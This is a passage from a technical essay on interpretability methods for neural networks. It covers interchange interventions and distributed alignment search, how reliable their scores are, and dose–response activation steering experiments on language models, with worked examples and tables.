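h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs, and h₁ looks like a reasonable place to find p.

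Suppose we run the network on (0, 1) and swap in h₁ from (1, 1). The algorithm now computes "true and true", so it outputs "true". But h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". This is the only failure among the 16 possible pairs of inputs. The IIA is therefore 94%, even though h₁ is a mixture of p and q.

The network's weights rotate the point (p, q) by 20°. If we rotate the two neurons' values back by 20°, we get exactly p and q as coordinates. Swapping the first coordinate and then rotating forward again by 20° gives the neurons the values they have on (1, 1), and the network outputs "true". All the other swaps also give the predicted answer.

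Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such rotations by training. The researcher chooses a layer and how many rotated coordinates to assign to each variable. For each pair of inputs, the program rotates both activations, copies the assigned coordinates from one to the other, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the rotation to make the outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed.

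Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a three-layer network that had learned a task about four objects. The right answer is "true" if the first two objects match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The hypothesised algorithm works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the first layer, DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 100%, while the best alignment with whole neurons reached only 73%. In the third layer, the IIA was close to 50% even with a rotation. A rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and leaves everything else to the last step did not do much better than chance in any layer.

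A perfect score doesn't show exactly what the network has stored. In the sum example, a group of neurons could hold 4 and 5 separately, with a later layer adding them, and the swap would still produce 14. To check for this, Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation to find an object's identity within the part of the activation they had matched to "the first two objects match". It did no better than chance, which suggests that the network had stored the comparison itself.

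The same check gave the opposite result for BERT, a language model that Geiger and colleagues had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. DAS found a perfect alignment with a variable for whether one word implies the other, as "taxi" implies "car". But the second rotation could split this variable into the identities of the two words with an IIA of up to 98%. So BERT had stored the two words together, not the relation between them. All these scores are the best of three runs, on the same data they used to train the rotations, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

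### Evidence of order, within a range

Suppose the adding network takes only whole numbers from 0 to 9. The sum of the first two numbers has 19 possible values and the third number has ten, so the algorithm predicts an output for each of 190 combinations. If a researcher tries 30 of these at random and the network gives the predicted output every time, she has good reason to expect the rest to work. If the mapping from sums to outputs were shuffled, the predictions would have failed almost immediately. She also can't renumber the settings to suit the results, because she calculates each sum from the input that supplies the swapped-in value before she sees what the swap does.

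However, L3's activations need not follow the order of the sums they represent. She sets L3 to its value for 9 by running the network on 4 and 5, without needing to know what that value is. L3 could be 0.3 for a sum of 8, 7.1 for 9 and 2.2 for 10, and every swap would still succeed as long as the rest of the network decoded these values correctly. Successful swaps would then show that the stored sum has a systematic effect on the output, but gradually increasing L3 would change the output erratically.

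Whether two objects match has only two possible values, like the flipped bit described earlier, so it provides no evidence about order. The perfect score on the matching task shows that the network combines two stored results by a known rule, but not that anyone could adjust a stored quantity in small steps.

Interchange interventions also test only values that some input produces. No two whole numbers add up to 9.5, and no two of the permitted numbers add up to 25, so swaps can't show whether the network would keep adding correctly with those sums or output nonsense.

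Even a swap between two ordinary inputs can create an activation that no input produces, because it combines part of one activation with the rest of another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested three common methods, including DAS, and found that each produced activations that differed from natural ones more than two sets of natural activations differed from each other. This can happen even when the intervention changes the behaviour as intended, so a high IIA doesn't show that the network was in a normal state when it gave the predicted answers.

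### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS can only rotate activations, and some concepts don't lie along straight directions. Curved maps could capture those concepts, but they need limits. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove under five assumptions that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, at least for swaps of values that inputs produce. Passing the test then doesn't show which algorithm the network uses.

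The two most important assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that each layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. Roughly speaking, a sufficiently complicated map can then carry out the algorithm in place of the network. It identifies both inputs from their activations, computes the algorithm's answer after the swap, and supplies an activation that makes the network output that answer.

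Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps in practice. They used the IOI task, in which a model completes a sentence with the right name, and an algorithm whose intermediate variable is the order of two names. With a curved map, they reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also aligned the algorithm with fully trained models that were too small to have learned it.

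One response is to allow only rotations. In a model with 410 million parameters, the IIA of rotations started low and rose roughly as the model learned the task, while that of a complicated curved map was nearly perfect throughout. This makes rotations look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this formally. Trusting them more depends on the network storing the variable along straight directions. Rotations can also exploit random structure if there is enough of it. When Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks, it did no better than chance in small ones, but its IIA rose above chance when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

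Testing the map on new values is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a curved map on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low. A map that had found a general variable for the order of the names should have worked for any names. Holding out only sentences isn't enough, because the curved maps did well on new sentences with familiar names. In the sum example, a researcher could train the map on pairs whose sums are below 12 and test it on larger sums.

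### Dormant pathways

A rotation can also give the right answers by a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrates this with a toy network that copies its input x to its output. The three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, since it is always zero but would change the output if it weren't. Only the third carries x to the output.

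Suppose we run the network on 1, which gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1), and swap in a value from a run on 3 along a direction that mixes the first two units equally. The first unit differs by 2 between the runs, and the swap splits this difference evenly between the two units, giving (2, 1, 1). The output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as if we had swapped the third unit. The mixture therefore appears to carry the input, even though the first unit, which varies with the input, has no effect on the output, and the second, which does have an effect, never varies.

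In the same paper, DAS found a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small that seemed to represent which name came first in the IOI task. Swapping along it lowered the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, but swapping the layer's entire activation, which includes that direction, raised it by 8%. When the experimenters removed the part of the direction that can't affect the rest of the network, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. Swapping along a direction in the residual stream lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference, and still lowered it by 127.5% after they removed the corresponding part.

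Several of the researchers who developed DAS disagree with this diagnosis. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that Makelov et al.'s definition of an illusion can also include intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the cases found in practice result from how Makelov et al. trained and evaluated the directions. The toy network gives them some support because, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* acknowledges, we can describe its hidden layer in rotated coordinates so that the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries the input. But for GPT-2, such a description would have to mix activations from different components, and the contrast between 46.7% and −8% is good evidence that the layer doesn't normally contribute through the learned direction.

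In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared swapping a direction learned by DAS with swapping the whole activation, which requires no training, at 18,221 places in six small language models. Swapping the learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of those places.

Swapping part of an activation can change the output more than swapping all of it, if swapping the rest would change the output in the opposite direction. Suppose a full swap changes an activation by (1, 0), and the output rises by the sum of the two entries, which is 1. If we swap only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1), the activation changes by about (0.85, 0.35) and the output rises by 1.2. This partial swap changes the second entry, even though that entry is the same for both inputs.

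Much of this excess comes from the usual way of training DAS, which rewards making the predicted answer more probable even when it is already the top answer. At the last activation before the output, directions trained this way typically had between 1.6 and 3 times the effect of replacing the entire input, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match that effect, the typical error was 3%.

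IIA can hide this problem when there are only two answers, because a swap that pushes the logit difference three times too far still counts as a success. In the adding network, by contrast, an output of 17 counts as a failure if the algorithm predicts 14. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of the whole swap next to that of the learned one. This takes little effort and is worth doing, although it wouldn't reveal the toy network's dormant pathway, where the two effects are equal.

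### Several explanations can pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can get a perfect score. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether either "A but not B" or "B but not A" is true. They tested both algorithms against the network, trying every way of matching the intermediate steps to groups of neurons.

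There were 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. A second search started with circuits, parts of the network that could compute XOR without the rest. It found 85 perfect circuits, and they had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as a set of logic gates. This ambiguity increased with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment.

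XOR is an unusually easy test to pass. Apart from noise that the experimenters added, there are only four possible inputs, and every intermediate result is either true or false, so different algorithms often give the same results by coincidence. A sum with 19 possible values gives more chances for their results to differ. Training the network on several logic gates at once also reduced the number of explanations, but it didn't eliminate the problem. More complicated inputs didn't eliminate it either. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s.

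They suggest that having many explanations may not matter if people want them only for prediction and control, and note that Wu and colleagues defended DAS partly on these grounds. This is convincing for control, since either of two perfect alignments would work, as with equivalent steering vectors. It is less convincing for explanation, because the alignments describe different steps in the network's computation. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. They also suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

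### How many swaps are enough

Researchers can rarely try every possible swap, so they estimate the IIA from a sample. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides error bounds for such estimates. If a researcher fixes the number of swaps in advance and draws them at random, the estimate will be within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ as long as the number of swaps n satisfies

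n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, she needs 738 swaps. For a margin of 1 point, she needs 18,445.

This formula isn't valid if she checks the results as they come in and stops when they look good. Asiaee also uses bounds that remain valid however often she checks, including one that narrows faster when the scores vary little. He tested them on a network that recognises handwritten digits and on simplified versions of it that kept only some of the 512 neurons in one layer. For one version with 256 neurons, the faster-narrowing bound needed 64 swaps to establish that the IIA was at least 90%, compared with 1,141 for a simpler method.

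Asiaee's result depended heavily on which swaps he sampled. Each swap replaced the values of a random subset of the 256 neurons with values from another image. The simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each neuron had a 10% chance of being replaced, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. So an IIA, like a specificity score, means little unless researchers also report how they chose the interventions. Asiaee adds that his bounds show how accurate the estimate is, not whether the network uses the proposed algorithm.

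An average can also hide a complete failure in part of the range. Suppose the adding network gives the predicted answer after every swap except those that put in a sum of 17 or 18. If all pairs of numbers from 0 to 9 are equally common, only 3 in 100 have sums that large, so the IIA is 97%. Reporting the accuracy separately for each swapped-in value, and sampling the rare values more often, would help show where the effect is systematic.

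## Turning a component up and down

In a dose–response experiment, a researcher moves an activation along a direction in steps and records the output at each step. The resulting dose–response curve shows whether the output consistently rises or falls as the activation moves further in that direction. The researcher chooses the activation values, whereas an interchange intervention sets a component only to values that some input produces.

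*From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which edits features of image models, uses three measures of whether responses change in order with the strength of an edit. It measures how often an edit moves the feature in the intended direction, whether every increase in strength increases the response, and the rank correlation between strength and response. Suppose that strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give responses of 0, 5, 3 and 8. Every edit raises the response above its value at strength 0, as intended, but the response falls between strengths 1 and 2, and the rank correlation is 0.8.

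Testing an intervention at one strength can show only the direction of its effect. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, had Mistral-7B add four-digit numbers while they pushed its activations towards larger numbers, always at a strength of 2. The answer rose in up to 73% of cases.

### Changing Karl Popper's year of birth

*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) is the clearest early test that used many intervention strengths. They asked language models questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" about six quantities: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each quantity, they used 1,000 well-known people or places. They recorded the model's activation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers, and its numeric answer.

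They then used partial least squares regression to find directions along which the activations and the answers vary together. The method starts with the strongest relationship, then adds directions that account for what the earlier ones don't explain. In Llama 2 13B, seven directions predicted the birth years the model gave with an R² of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

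Heinzerling and Inui tested whether the model used these directions by moving activations along one direction at a time, for 100 new names per quantity. They took 80 steps along each direction, covering the range found in the original 1,000 names. They edited five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens at once, because models often compensate for edits.

Without intervention, Llama 2 13B correctly answers that Popper was born in 1902. The table shows its answers for three of the birth-year directions at some of the published settings. Edit strength is scaled from −1 to 1.

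| Edit strength | Direction 5 | Direction 1 | Direction 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1880 | 1815 | 1906 |
| −0.4 | 1882 | 1619 | 1901 |
| −0.3 | 1882 | 1883 | 1902 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 | 1902 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.2 | 1929 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.4 | 1957 | 1932 | 1902 |
| 0.6 | 1968 | 1932 | 1929 |
| 0.8 | 2012 | 1941 | 1929 |
| 1.0 | 2012 | 1941 | 1929 |
| Rank correlation, all published settings | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.39 |

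Direction 5 has the most consistent effect. As its strength increases, the answer rises from 1880 to 2012 and never falls. The rank correlation is 0.98 instead of 1 only because the answer sometimes stays the same from one setting to the next. These plateaus and the jumps between them limit control. The answer goes from 1968 at a strength of 0.7 to 2012 at 0.8, and no published setting gives a year in between.

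Adjusting direction 6 has little systematic effect. The birth year the model gives for Popper stays at or near 1902 over much of the range, and both the most negative setting and the positive settings make it later.

Direction 1 is orderly at positive strengths but not at negative ones. The answer drops from 1883 to 1619 at −0.4, stays there until −0.7, returns to 1888 at −0.8 and ends at 1815. The rank correlation is still 0.91 because it measures only the order of the years, not the size of the gaps between them. Someone who had tried only −0.3 and −0.8 would expect about 1885 at −0.5, which is 266 years too late.

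Direction 1 was most strongly related to the model's answers in the regression, but direction 5 gave better control over Popper's birth year. With six directions to choose from, one was likely to look good by luck, so this example doesn't show that direction 5 would also work best for other people.

The output can also jump by orders of magnitude even when the rank correlation is high. When Heinzerling and Inui asked for the population of Zittau, a German town, the model output 40,000 without intervention. One step of 0.1 along the main population direction raised this to 10 million, and further steps raised it to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. The rank correlation was 0.98. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the model tends to output numbers that are common in its training data, such as the populations of China and the world.

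### Other quantities and side effects

The mean rank correlations across held-out names in Llama 2 13B were 0.88 for elevation, 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Longitude was bound to score low because it jumps from 180° to −180° halfway around the world. Quantities that were easier to decode did not always respond more regularly to edits. Elevation was by far the hardest of the six quantities to predict from activations (R² of 0.43, compared with at least 0.79 for the others), but it responded more regularly than population did.

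The edits also changed answers to other questions. Moving along a birth-year direction shifted the death year the model gave, with an average rank correlation of 0.68. Some of this is reasonable, since someone born a century later probably died later too. But side effects were widespread. In Llama 2 13B, the average rank correlation was 0.85 for the intended quantity and 0.58 for the others. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the figures were 0.65 and 0.53. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use shared directions for "larger" and "smaller", whatever the question is about. If so, an edit meant to change the birth year would shift numerical answers in general.

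The researchers found similar patterns in other models, but tested only famous names, common quantities and English questions. They also edited one direction at a time, although the regressions suggest that each quantity is spread over several. Editing several directions together might give finer control.

### Switching languages

Steering strength has no natural unit, so a strength of 5 may be mild in one layer and destructive in another. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) made it easier to interpret by setting a strength of 1 equal to the average distance between a model's activations on two languages. To find the direction from English to Chinese, for example, the study used up to 20,000 pairs of translated sentences and chose the main axis of variation that best separated the two languages. It tested strengths from 0 to 30 on three language pairs in seven models with 1 to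 27 billion parameters, and collected about 1.32 million outputs.

Qwen 3.5-2B wrote almost no Chinese in reply to English prompts. Adding a vector at layer 18 with a strength of 5 made 99.4% of the characters Chinese. A random vector of the same length produced only 2.7%, so the change was not a general effect of adding a vector that large. The evidence was weaker for some larger Qwen models, where random vectors also pushed Chinese replies noticeably towards English.

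Srivastav found that steering towards English was easier than steering away from it in all eight comparisons that involved English. In Qwen 3.5-9B, across the layers and strengths he tried, 82.5% of outputs succeeded when he steered from Chinese to English, but only 6.6% did when he steered from English to Chinese. He counted an output as a success if it scored at least 0.8 for the target language and wasn't too repetitive. Neither direction had a consistent advantage between Chinese and Spanish. The most effective layers differed from model to model.

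Output language is a poor test of fine adjustment, because people usually want a reply in one language or the other. At one intermediate setting, the model began its reply in Chinese and finished it in English. The share of Chinese characters then has a middle value, but the reply is a mixture of two outputs, not an output between them. These results are good evidence that the intervention can reliably switch the output language, and weaker evidence that it can adjust outputs by degrees.

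### Choosing a number

In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B to pick a number between 1 and 30, a task with thirty equally acceptable answers. They changed the activation of a single MLP neuron just before the model answered.

They predicted in advance that raising a certain neuron in layer 29 would make 17 more likely relative to 23, and that lowering it would do the opposite. For a neuron in layer 34, they predicted the reverse. They tested one positive and one negative dose of each neuron on 18 wordings of the request, for a total of 72 edits. Seventy changed the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) by more than 0.05 in the predicted direction, and none changed them that much in the other direction. They had used twelve of the wordings to choose the neurons, but on the other six, 22 of the 24 edits still met the 0.05 threshold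 in the predicted direction.

Control edits to other neurons changed the residual stream by the same amount. The control for the layer 29 neuron also passed 20 of 36 tests, although its average effect was about a tenth as large as the neuron's. An effect in the expected direction is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is special.

Huang and Liu also varied the dose of the layer 29 neuron in small steps on one wording and measured the log-odds of 17 over 15. The log-odds fell gradually as the dose increased, but the answer switched from 17 to 15 between 0.875 times the standard dose and the full dose. By interpolation, the two answers were equally likely at about 0.93 times the standard dose.

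They chose this wording because it was the only one on which an edit had changed the most likely number. The two numbers were almost tied beforehand, with log-odds of 0.39, compared with a median of 19.8 over all 18 wordings. The standard dose lowered the log-odds by an average of 0.28, so a typical wording would need about 70 times that dose if the effect stayed proportional. That would change the neuron's activation by about 127, when its natural value on the near-tied wording was about −10.

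On the near-tied wording, the same edit lowered the probability of 17 from 60% to 49% and raised that of 15 from 40% to 51%. The probability of 23, already below one in a million, fell by a larger proportion than that of 17, so 17 became more likely relative to 23. Someone who compared only 17 and 23 would have wrongly concluded that the edit made 17 more likely overall.

Ablation would have been a poor way to predict this result. When Huang and Liu asked the model for a number between 1 and 40, setting the neuron to zero raised the share of 17s from 2% to 77%. On the near-tied wording, the standard dose also moved the neuron towards zero, from −9.9 to −8.0, but made 17 less likely. The two results are compatible because the ranges and wordings differed.

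Huang and Liu also tried to predict how the edit would change the probabilities of all thirty numbers. For each wording, they used the median response from the other seventeen wordings. Their predictions had 89% less error than assuming no change, but they missed the switch from 17 to 15. A small error in the log-odds is enough to get the answer wrong when two numbers are nearly tied.

### Why curves have different shapes

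The shape of the curve relating output to steering strength depends partly on how the output is measured. In the toy model with "Paris" and "Berlin", the logit difference changed in proportion to steering strength, while the probability followed an S-shaped curve that levelled off near 0% and 100%. The top answer changed at a threshold.

A curve can also rise and then fall. Suppose the toy model has a third token, "Bonn", and a new steering vector raises the logit of "Berlin" by 1 per unit of strength and the logit of "Bonn" by 2, but doesn't change the logit of "Paris".

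| Steering strength | Logits for Paris, Berlin, Bonn | Probability of "Berlin" | Probability of "Bonn" | Probability of either German city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 1, −2 | 4.7% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 2 | 4, 3, 2 | 24% | 9% | 33% |
| 3 | 4, 4, 4 | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6 | 24% | 67% | 91% |
| 6 | 4, 7, 10 | 4.7% | 95% | 99.8% |

The logit of "Berlin" rises with each increase in steering strength, but its probability peaks at a strength of 3 because "Bonn" then overtakes it. The probability of naming a German city keeps rising. Whether this steering has an orderly effect therefore depends on whether we want a particular city or any German city.

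In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that this pattern is general in a simplified language model. As steering towards a concept gets stronger, the probabilities of most of the concept's tokens rise and then fall, a few keep rising, and the concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve. The strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the prompt. They found the same patterns in eleven real models steered towards concepts such as joy and evil, although the total probability curve was sometimes irregular because the model began to produce punctuation.

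An S-shaped curve is almost straight near its middle, so an effect can look proportional over a short range of strengths. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that straight lines fitted Llama-3.1-8B's responses well for all five moral concerns it studied, with R² of at least 0.90. R² measures how closely the points follow a line, not its slope, and one of the two steering methods gave nearly flat lines for authority and loyalty.

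Some reversals are less certain. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes made a second, better attempt at an answer while being steered, most often at intermediate strengths. That makes sense if weak steering leaves little to correct and strong steering prevents the correction. But even at the peak, these second attempts occurred in only 1.0% of about 226 responses, which is two or three responses.

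The way researchers choose components can also make effects look more orderly than they are. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons that respond to the size of numbers in 17 models. Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with the number found only those whose activity rose or fell steadily as the number increased, and missed those that responded most to numbers of a particular size.

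### Steering as a change of prior

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2025) explains the S-shaped curve in terms of belief. In Bayesian statistics, a hypothesis has prior odds, which are its odds before seeing the evidence. To get the odds afterwards, we multiply the prior odds by the probability of the evidence under the hypothesis divided by its probability under the alternative. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition.

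Bigelow and colleagues apply this to concepts such as a narcissistic persona. Examples of narcissistic answers in the prompt act as evidence that the model should answer in this way, while steering changes the prior odds. In their account,

log-odds of the concept = b + aα + γNᵏ

where b is the starting log-odds, α is the steering strength and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The exponent k is below 1, so each extra example counts for less. The researchers estimate a, b, γ and k from the model's behaviour.

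The term aα comes from the linear representation hypothesis. If the log-odds depend linearly on how far the activation lies along the concept's direction, then each unit of steering adds the same amount to the log-odds, regardless of the prompt.

For example, suppose the log-odds are 2α − 6 + √N. Without steering, the persona becomes more likely than not after 36 examples, because √36 = 6. This takes 16 examples at a strength of 1 and 4 at a strength of 2. Near these points, a slight change in strength or one more example can change the behaviour sharply.

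To test the account, Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about whether it would say various statements, with 1,000 questions for each of five personas, including narcissism, psychopathy and moral nihilism. They varied the steering strength and put up to 128 examples in the prompt. The account predicts S-shaped curves for both steering and examples, and it predicts how far steering shifts the number of examples needed. They fitted the formula to the results at some steering strengths and used it to predict the results at others. The correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.98 for the probabilities and was 0.97 for the crossing points.

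This is strong evidence that the effect is systematic, because the formula predicted the effects of strengths that the researchers had left out of the fit. But they used strengths from −3 to 3 for three personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two, concentrating on the range where the effect was orderly, and the formula fails at larger strengths. It also describes averages over many questions and covers only concepts that are either present or absent. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

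The evidence for the formula is stronger than the evidence that the model has beliefs. The logit difference also changes linearly with steering strength in the toy model, which nobody would describe as having beliefs. It is more distinctive that the effects of steering and examples add together, but any mechanism in which both contribute to the same logit would also produce this result.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) extends the formula to higher strengths. It adds a factor that weakens the effect as steering moves an activation away from the activation manifold, the curved surface on which the network's natural activations lie. With this factor, the log-odds rise almost linearly at low strengths, then bend or collapse at higher ones. The extended formula fitted most of the measured curves with an R² above 0.95.

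### Telling an effect from a breakdown

Under very strong steering, a model's output barely depends on its prompt. A transformer rescales the residual stream before it computes the logits. If the steering vector is much larger than the rest of the stream, the rescaled result is almost the same whatever the prompt was. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits then approach fixed values that depend only on the steering vector. With steering toward "joy" at a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness" and "laughter". A test that counts joyful words would give this model a high score, even though it could no longer answer a question.

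Srivastav's test on 200 school science questions shows the same problem. He asked Qwen 3.5-2B the questions in English and steered it towards Chinese.

| Condition | Replies with Chinese reasoning | Replies with a valid answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| Instruction to use Chinese | 70.5% | 99% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98% | 87% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

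Strong steering scored best on language, but the other columns show that it destroyed the model's ability to answer. Moderate steering mostly damaged the format of the replies, since 92.5% of the valid answers were still correct.

Researchers can detect many breakdowns automatically. Srivastav measured how often the text repeated itself and the entropy of the tokens, which usually falls when a model gets stuck on a few words. He tested 20 combinations of model and direction across every layer, and in all of them strong steering eventually caused some kind of failure in the later layers.

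These checks miss errors in fluent text. In one case, the unsteered model replied in Chinese that Bob Dylan had won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, but when steered into English, it wrote that he had never won it. To catch such changes, Srivastav had a language model compare unlabeled steered and unsteered replies. Even in one of the most successful settings, it judged that only 13 of 18 steered replies (72%) preserved the facts.

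Failed outputs can also distort the curve if researchers leave them out. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, Fan (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer questionnaires as 100 simulated people while steering it towards gratitude. The gratitude ratings rose with steering strength. At a strength of about 2.7, they matched the ratings the model gave after writing about a time of feeling grateful. But at the highest strength, 3.9, only 72% of the simulated people gave usable answers, so the average there leaves out the other 28%, whose ratings might have been different.

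Fan also ran the questionnaire with neither the vector nor the writing task, since a dose–response curve needs a zero point that differs from the other points only in strength. Leaving out the writing task changed some ratings by itself, so comparing the steered answers only with those from the original procedure would have made these changes look like effects of the vector.

Correcting for nonspecific effects can change how the effect of steering varies with its strength. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* measured strength relative to the size of the activations and controlled for specificity, and found that the effect rose and then fell instead of growing steadily. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a similar sequence in which behaviour first changes, then reaches a "sweet spot", and finally collapses. Some side effects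 are harder to classify. In Qwen2.5 models, stronger emotion steering produced Chinese words that matched the intended emotion, so steering still controlled the emotion but not the language.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that when the steering strength is near zero, the probability of the concept changes roughly in proportion to the strength, while the model's average error in predicting ordinary text increases with the square of the strength. Halving a small strength therefore roughly halves the effect but cuts the damage to about a quarter. They recommend finding the strength at which the model starts to collapse, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps the damage within a chosen limit.

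## Moving between two values along different paths

The steering experiments described so far pushed activations along straight lines. If the outputs along a line come in no sensible order, the component may work like the shuffled dial, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong path. To find out which, the researcher can keep the component and the two endpoints the same and change only the path between them.

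### Two routes from Monday to Thursday

Wurgaft and colleagues compared two such routes in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They recorded the last token's activation at layer 28, about three layers before the end, and the probability of each possible answer. They combined the probability of all other tokens into a single "other" category.

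They then averaged the activations over all questions with the same correct answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both counted towards Wednesday's average. They kept only the 64 directions along which the activations varied most and drew a smooth curve through the averages as their estimate of the activation manifold. The curve was a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open curve for letters and ages. They built a second curve, the behaviour manifold, from the model's answer probabilities in much the same way.

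Suppose h₀ is the average activation for Monday, h₁ is the average for Thursday, and t runs from 0 to 1. The two paths are

straight line: h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

curve: h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

The first formula mixes two activations. The second mixes two positions on the curve, u₀ and u₁, and the function s maps the resulting position to an activation.

If the seven averages lay evenly around a circle of radius 1, u would be an angle, with Monday at 0° and Thursday at 154°. The curve between them passes through Tuesday (51°) a third of the way along and Wednesday (103°) two thirds of the way along. The straight line cuts across the inside of the circle, and its midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre. Researchers call such points off-manifold because ordinary inputs don't produce activations there.

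On a flat circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is closer to Tuesday and Wednesday (0.81) than to Monday and Thursday (0.97), so the circle alone wouldn't make the answers jump. But real activations have many more dimensions. Suppose each day's average also extends 0.6 in a direction at right angles to the circle and to the other days' directions. The midpoint is then 1.06 from Monday and Thursday, and 1.09 from Tuesday and Wednesday. If the model answered with the nearest day, its answer along the line would switch directly from Monday to Thursday. A curve through the seven averages would still pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

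### Ordered answers and jumps

For up to 50 pairs of values in each task, Wurgaft and colleagues took 50 points along each path. They put the activation at each point into the model on 16 prompts and averaged the resulting probabilities.

Moving along the curve shifted probability through neighbouring days in order. Moving along the straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours, which the paper calls "teleportation". Near the middle of some lines, the combined probability of tokens unrelated to the task was higher than that of any single answer.

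They also compared distances between activations with distances along the behaviour manifold, and measured how far the steered outputs strayed from natural ones. For the second measure, they took the output p at each point, found the nearest point q on the behaviour manifold, and calculated

D(p, q) = −ln Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)

The total over all 50 points is lower for more natural paths.

| Task | Distance correlation, curve | Distance correlation, straight line | Departure from natural outputs, curve | Departure from natural outputs, straight line |
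|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curve did better on both measures in every task. But a high distance correlation doesn't rule out jumps. For weekdays, straight-line distances correlated with output distances as strongly as distances along the curve did for months, yet straight paths between weekdays still produced jumps.

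The departures on weekdays were also fairly small. If an output splits evenly between Monday and Thursday, and the nearest natural output puts all its probability on Monday, D is 0.35. Three such points would add up to more than the straight line's total of 0.93. The measure also does not account for order, since a path that produced a natural "Monday" output at all 50 points would score zero.

The two conditions differed in more than the path. On the curve, the experimenters replaced the activation only along the 64 directions and kept the rest of what the prompt had produced. On the straight line, they replaced the entire activation. Some of the unnatural outputs could therefore have come from erasing what the prompt had produced outside those 64 directions, rather than from the path itself.

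*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* removes this difference by confining both paths to the same 64 directions, in the instruction-tuned version of the model. The departures on weekdays were almost identical, at 0.1014 for the line and 0.1011 for the curve, and the line did slightly better on months and ages. These scores aren't comparable with the totals in the table because the prompts and model differed. However, neither path steered well. On weekdays, the most likely token was the name of a day at only 4–5% of the points. The curve kept more of its advantage in order, still passing through more of the in-between months, letters and ages than the line did.

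### Starting from the outputs

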